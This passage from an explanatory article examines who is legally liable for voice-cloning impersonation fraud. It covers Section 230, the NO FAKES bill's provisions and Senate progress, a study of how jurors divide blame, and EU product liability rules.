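Two of the federation's other arguments are weaker. It quotes a sentence in Section 230 that preserves state laws "consistent with this section", but the next sentence bars liability under inconsistent state laws, so the quotation does not show whether a state claim would survive. It also points to an exception for federal criminal law, which would not help the FTC or a state in a civil case. *Roommates.com* and *Lemmon* are also not binding in Florida, where Speechify has its headquarters, because they come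 from an appeals court in the western United States.

Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, which gives plaintiffs another way around it. Appeals courts disagree on whether this exception includes state laws on a person's likeness. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in 2021 that it does, in a case the newsreader Karen Hepp brought against Facebook. The Ninth Circuit, which covers western states, has held that the exception includes only federal law.

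Neither the FTC nor any state appears to have announced a case against Speechify, and no court appears to have decided whether a voice-cloning company must pay for a customer's impersonation fraud. The closest major ruling concerned Lovo's own conduct. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that the company obtained their recordings under false pretences and sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let them pursue claims for breach of contract, misuse of their voices and deceptive practices. The ruling shows that older state laws can cover a synthetic voice, but it is less useful to a fraud victim because Lovo itself chose whose voices to sell.

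### The NO FAKES bill

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that the Judiciary Committee reported in amended form on 24 June, would give every individual a federal right to authorise "digital replicas" of their voice or likeness. It defines these as newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representations that are readily identifiable as that person. People could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it during their lifetime. The right would pass to their heirs and could last up to 70 years after death.

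The bill would impose liability for two kinds of conduct. One is making an unauthorised replica available to the public. The other is supplying a product or service that meets any of three conditions:

- its maker primarily designed it to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals";
- it has only limited commercial use apart from producing them;
- its maker markets it for that purpose.

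The words "specifically identified" exclude most voice-cloning tools, because a service that clones whatever recording a user uploads is not designed around any particular person. The bill also states that the supplier of such a tool is not liable, directly or indirectly, for replicas that its users publish. It makes no exception for a supplier that ignores reports, so the voice company in the opening example could do nothing after Monday and still not be liable under this bill.

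| Situation | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|
| A company sells a "simulator" of a named politician without permission | Liable, if it knows or deliberately avoids knowing that the product is of the forbidden kind |
| A company sells a general cloning tool, and a customer publishes a fake | The customer is liable; the company is not |
| The company ignores a report about that customer | No change |
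| The company also leaves the reported clip on its public share page | Probably liable, for displaying the clip |
| A volunteer publishes a general voice model with open weights | Not liable |
| A volunteer publishes a model trained to imitate one named singer | Possibly liable |

The bill also probably does not cover a typical family fraud, because it bans making replicas available "to the public", and a call to one grandmother is hard to describe that way. The New Hampshire robocall, which went to thousands of people, would fit much better.

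The bill places more duties on platforms. A person, or someone acting for them, could send a signed notice that identifies the replica and where to find it. To keep its legal protection, the platform would have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the clip's digital fingerprint. Under the bill's definition, a fingerprint must make a false match practically impossible. That protects innocent uploads, but a user could probably avoid a match by editing the clip.

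Under the bill, someone whose material a platform removes could send a counter-notice. It would need a physical signature witnessed by a notary, the sender's contact details, and a statement under penalty of perjury explaining the mistake. The platform could then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sued first. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim in a complaint would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether the clip is satire or news would count as a knowing misrepresentation.

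A complainant could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders an online service to identify the uploader. The clerk would check the paperwork, but no judge would first consider whether the claim had merit. This would be much cheaper for victims than an ordinary lawsuit, but it would also make it easy to identify an anonymous critic. The subpoena may not help people trace the maker of a cloned voice, because a company that mainly generates audio counts as an online service under the bill only if it chooses to register an agent for complaints.

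An individual would owe at least $5,000 in damages for each work that contains an unauthorised replica, and a company that isn't an online service would owe at least $25,000. An online service that had made no good-faith effort to follow the removal rules could owe up to $750,000 for each work. Plaintiffs could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, if that total were higher. Labelling a clip as AI-generated would not be a defence, so a clip that complied with Google's disclosure policy could still violate the law.

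The bill states that it is an intellectual property law, which would remove the Section 230 defence. It would not require services to monitor for replicas. Under the bill, a service's voluntary use of a removal tool would not by itself prove that it knew about a violation. Without that clause, services would have a reason not to look for violations.

### Who supports the bill, and where it stands

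The current NO FAKES Act is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The recording industry's trade association has campaigned for it, and S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition that also includes Hollywood and major technology firms. The bill's protection for general-purpose tools makes the technology firms' support easier to understand. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*).

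Some senators who voted for the bill had reservations. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, while Alex Padilla commented on the burden on platforms. On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's lead sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he asked whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech and presented it as a protection against scams. Chris Coons, the other lead sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

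Courts would probably protect Cruz's examples, since the bill exempts satire, parody, commentary and news. But most disputes would end before reaching court. A platform that receives a notice about a parody keeps its protection by removing the parody, and the satirist then has to find a notary and wait two weeks. The objection is therefore stronger against the removal procedure than against the right.

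Coats (2026) reported in *First Amendment Concerns Delay Radio's AI Deepfake Shield* that the bill had stalled by 8 October, and it does not appear to have moved since. ArcaMax reported that Blackburn had also tried to include it in a larger package that would override some state AI laws, but according to Raw Story, Cruz told Trump the package had no realistic chance in the Senate. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

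### How jurors might divide the blame

If a fraud victim's case against a developer went to trial, a jury might have to divide the fault among the victim, the developer and the person who used the tool. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when jurors also blame the AI, which cannot be sued or pay damages (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026).

The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research service. Each person read two of four short scenarios and divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, its user and the AI system. They then told participants that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In a third round, participants learned how their percentages would affect the compensation.

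In the fake-kidnapping scenario, a scammer cloned the voice of a woman who had posted videos on TikTok, and her husband paid without checking the story. Participants assigned some fault to the AI in 15.6 percent of answers about this case. The figure was close to 40 percent for two scenarios, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data, in which the researchers had given the company a causal role. Across all four scenarios, 36 percent of participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI at least once.

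Nguyen and colleagues' main finding is that participants redistributed blame after removing the AI, a shift they call "blame leakage". One participant, judging the leaked manuscript case, first gave 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. After removing the AI, this participant raised the victim's share to 25 percent, lowered the company's to 30 and raised the user's to 45.

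If the company should absorb all of the AI's share of the blame, too much went to the victim or user in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, too much went to them in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The second figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because the first also counts people who only raised everyone's share in proportion.

These shifts can be expensive for a victim. If a jury in the $9,000 bail fraud described earlier assigned 5 percent of the fault to the grandmother, 10 percent to the voice company and 85 percent to a scammer nobody can find, the amount she could recover would depend on the state.

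| Rule | What the voice company pays |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $900 |
| Any defendant can be made to pay the full award, less the victim's share | $8,550 |
| A victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing | $0 |

After learning the rule, participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross one of these thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could adopt the second rule for companies and users that handle generative AI carelessly, without much risk that juries would adjust their findings to defeat it. The rule would help victims like the grandmother most, because the company is often the only defendant anyone can find. It would also make a company that was 10 percent at fault pay 95 percent of the loss.

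The study can't predict a real verdict. Each participant read one paragraph, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and did not deliberate with other jurors. The 15.6 percent probably represents only about 15 answers, and the leakage figures combine all four scenarios. More importantly, the researchers designed the fake-kidnapping case so that the company had not helped to cause the harm. They did not test a company that had ignored a warning, which jurors might judge much more harshly.

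### Weak design, poor response and the cost to small developers

Liability for a poor response is easier to justify than liability for weak design. The company knows which account is involved and can freeze it with little effort. A court can also judge the response from a few facts, such as when the report arrived, what it contained and what the company did next. Judging a design is harder because the court has to decide how good a consent check should have been, and the technology may have changed by the time of the trial.

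A rule that made developers liable only for how they respond to warnings would rarely apply, because few victims know which company to warn. It would also leave the first victim of every scammer without a claim. And it would give companies a reason to make reporting difficult, unless the law treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as the U.S. Senate bill does for the conduct it covers.

The two kinds of liability also burden small companies differently. The cost of handling reports grows with the number of customers, and even a firm with two employees can read its email and freeze an account. A reliable consent check or script filter costs a lot to build even for a company with few users, although a small firm may be able to buy one. Lawsuits threaten a small firm more than either of these costs. Under the NO FAKES bill, a winning plaintiff would always recover legal fees, but a winning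 defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. A small developer with a good defence might therefore settle because it could not afford its legal fees even if it won.

A duty to respond would barely affect developers of open-weight models, but a broad duty of safe design could make them liable for copies they can no longer change. Some would leave out voice cloning, as Microsoft did with its later VibeVoice model. Others might publish anonymously or stop publishing, and people who need a free synthetic voice would be worse off.

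European law partly avoids this problem. New EU rules will make companies strictly liable for defective products, including software, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they would normally apply to a company's paid voice service but not to a volunteer's voice model. They will do little for most fraud victims, however, because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money that someone was tricked into sending.
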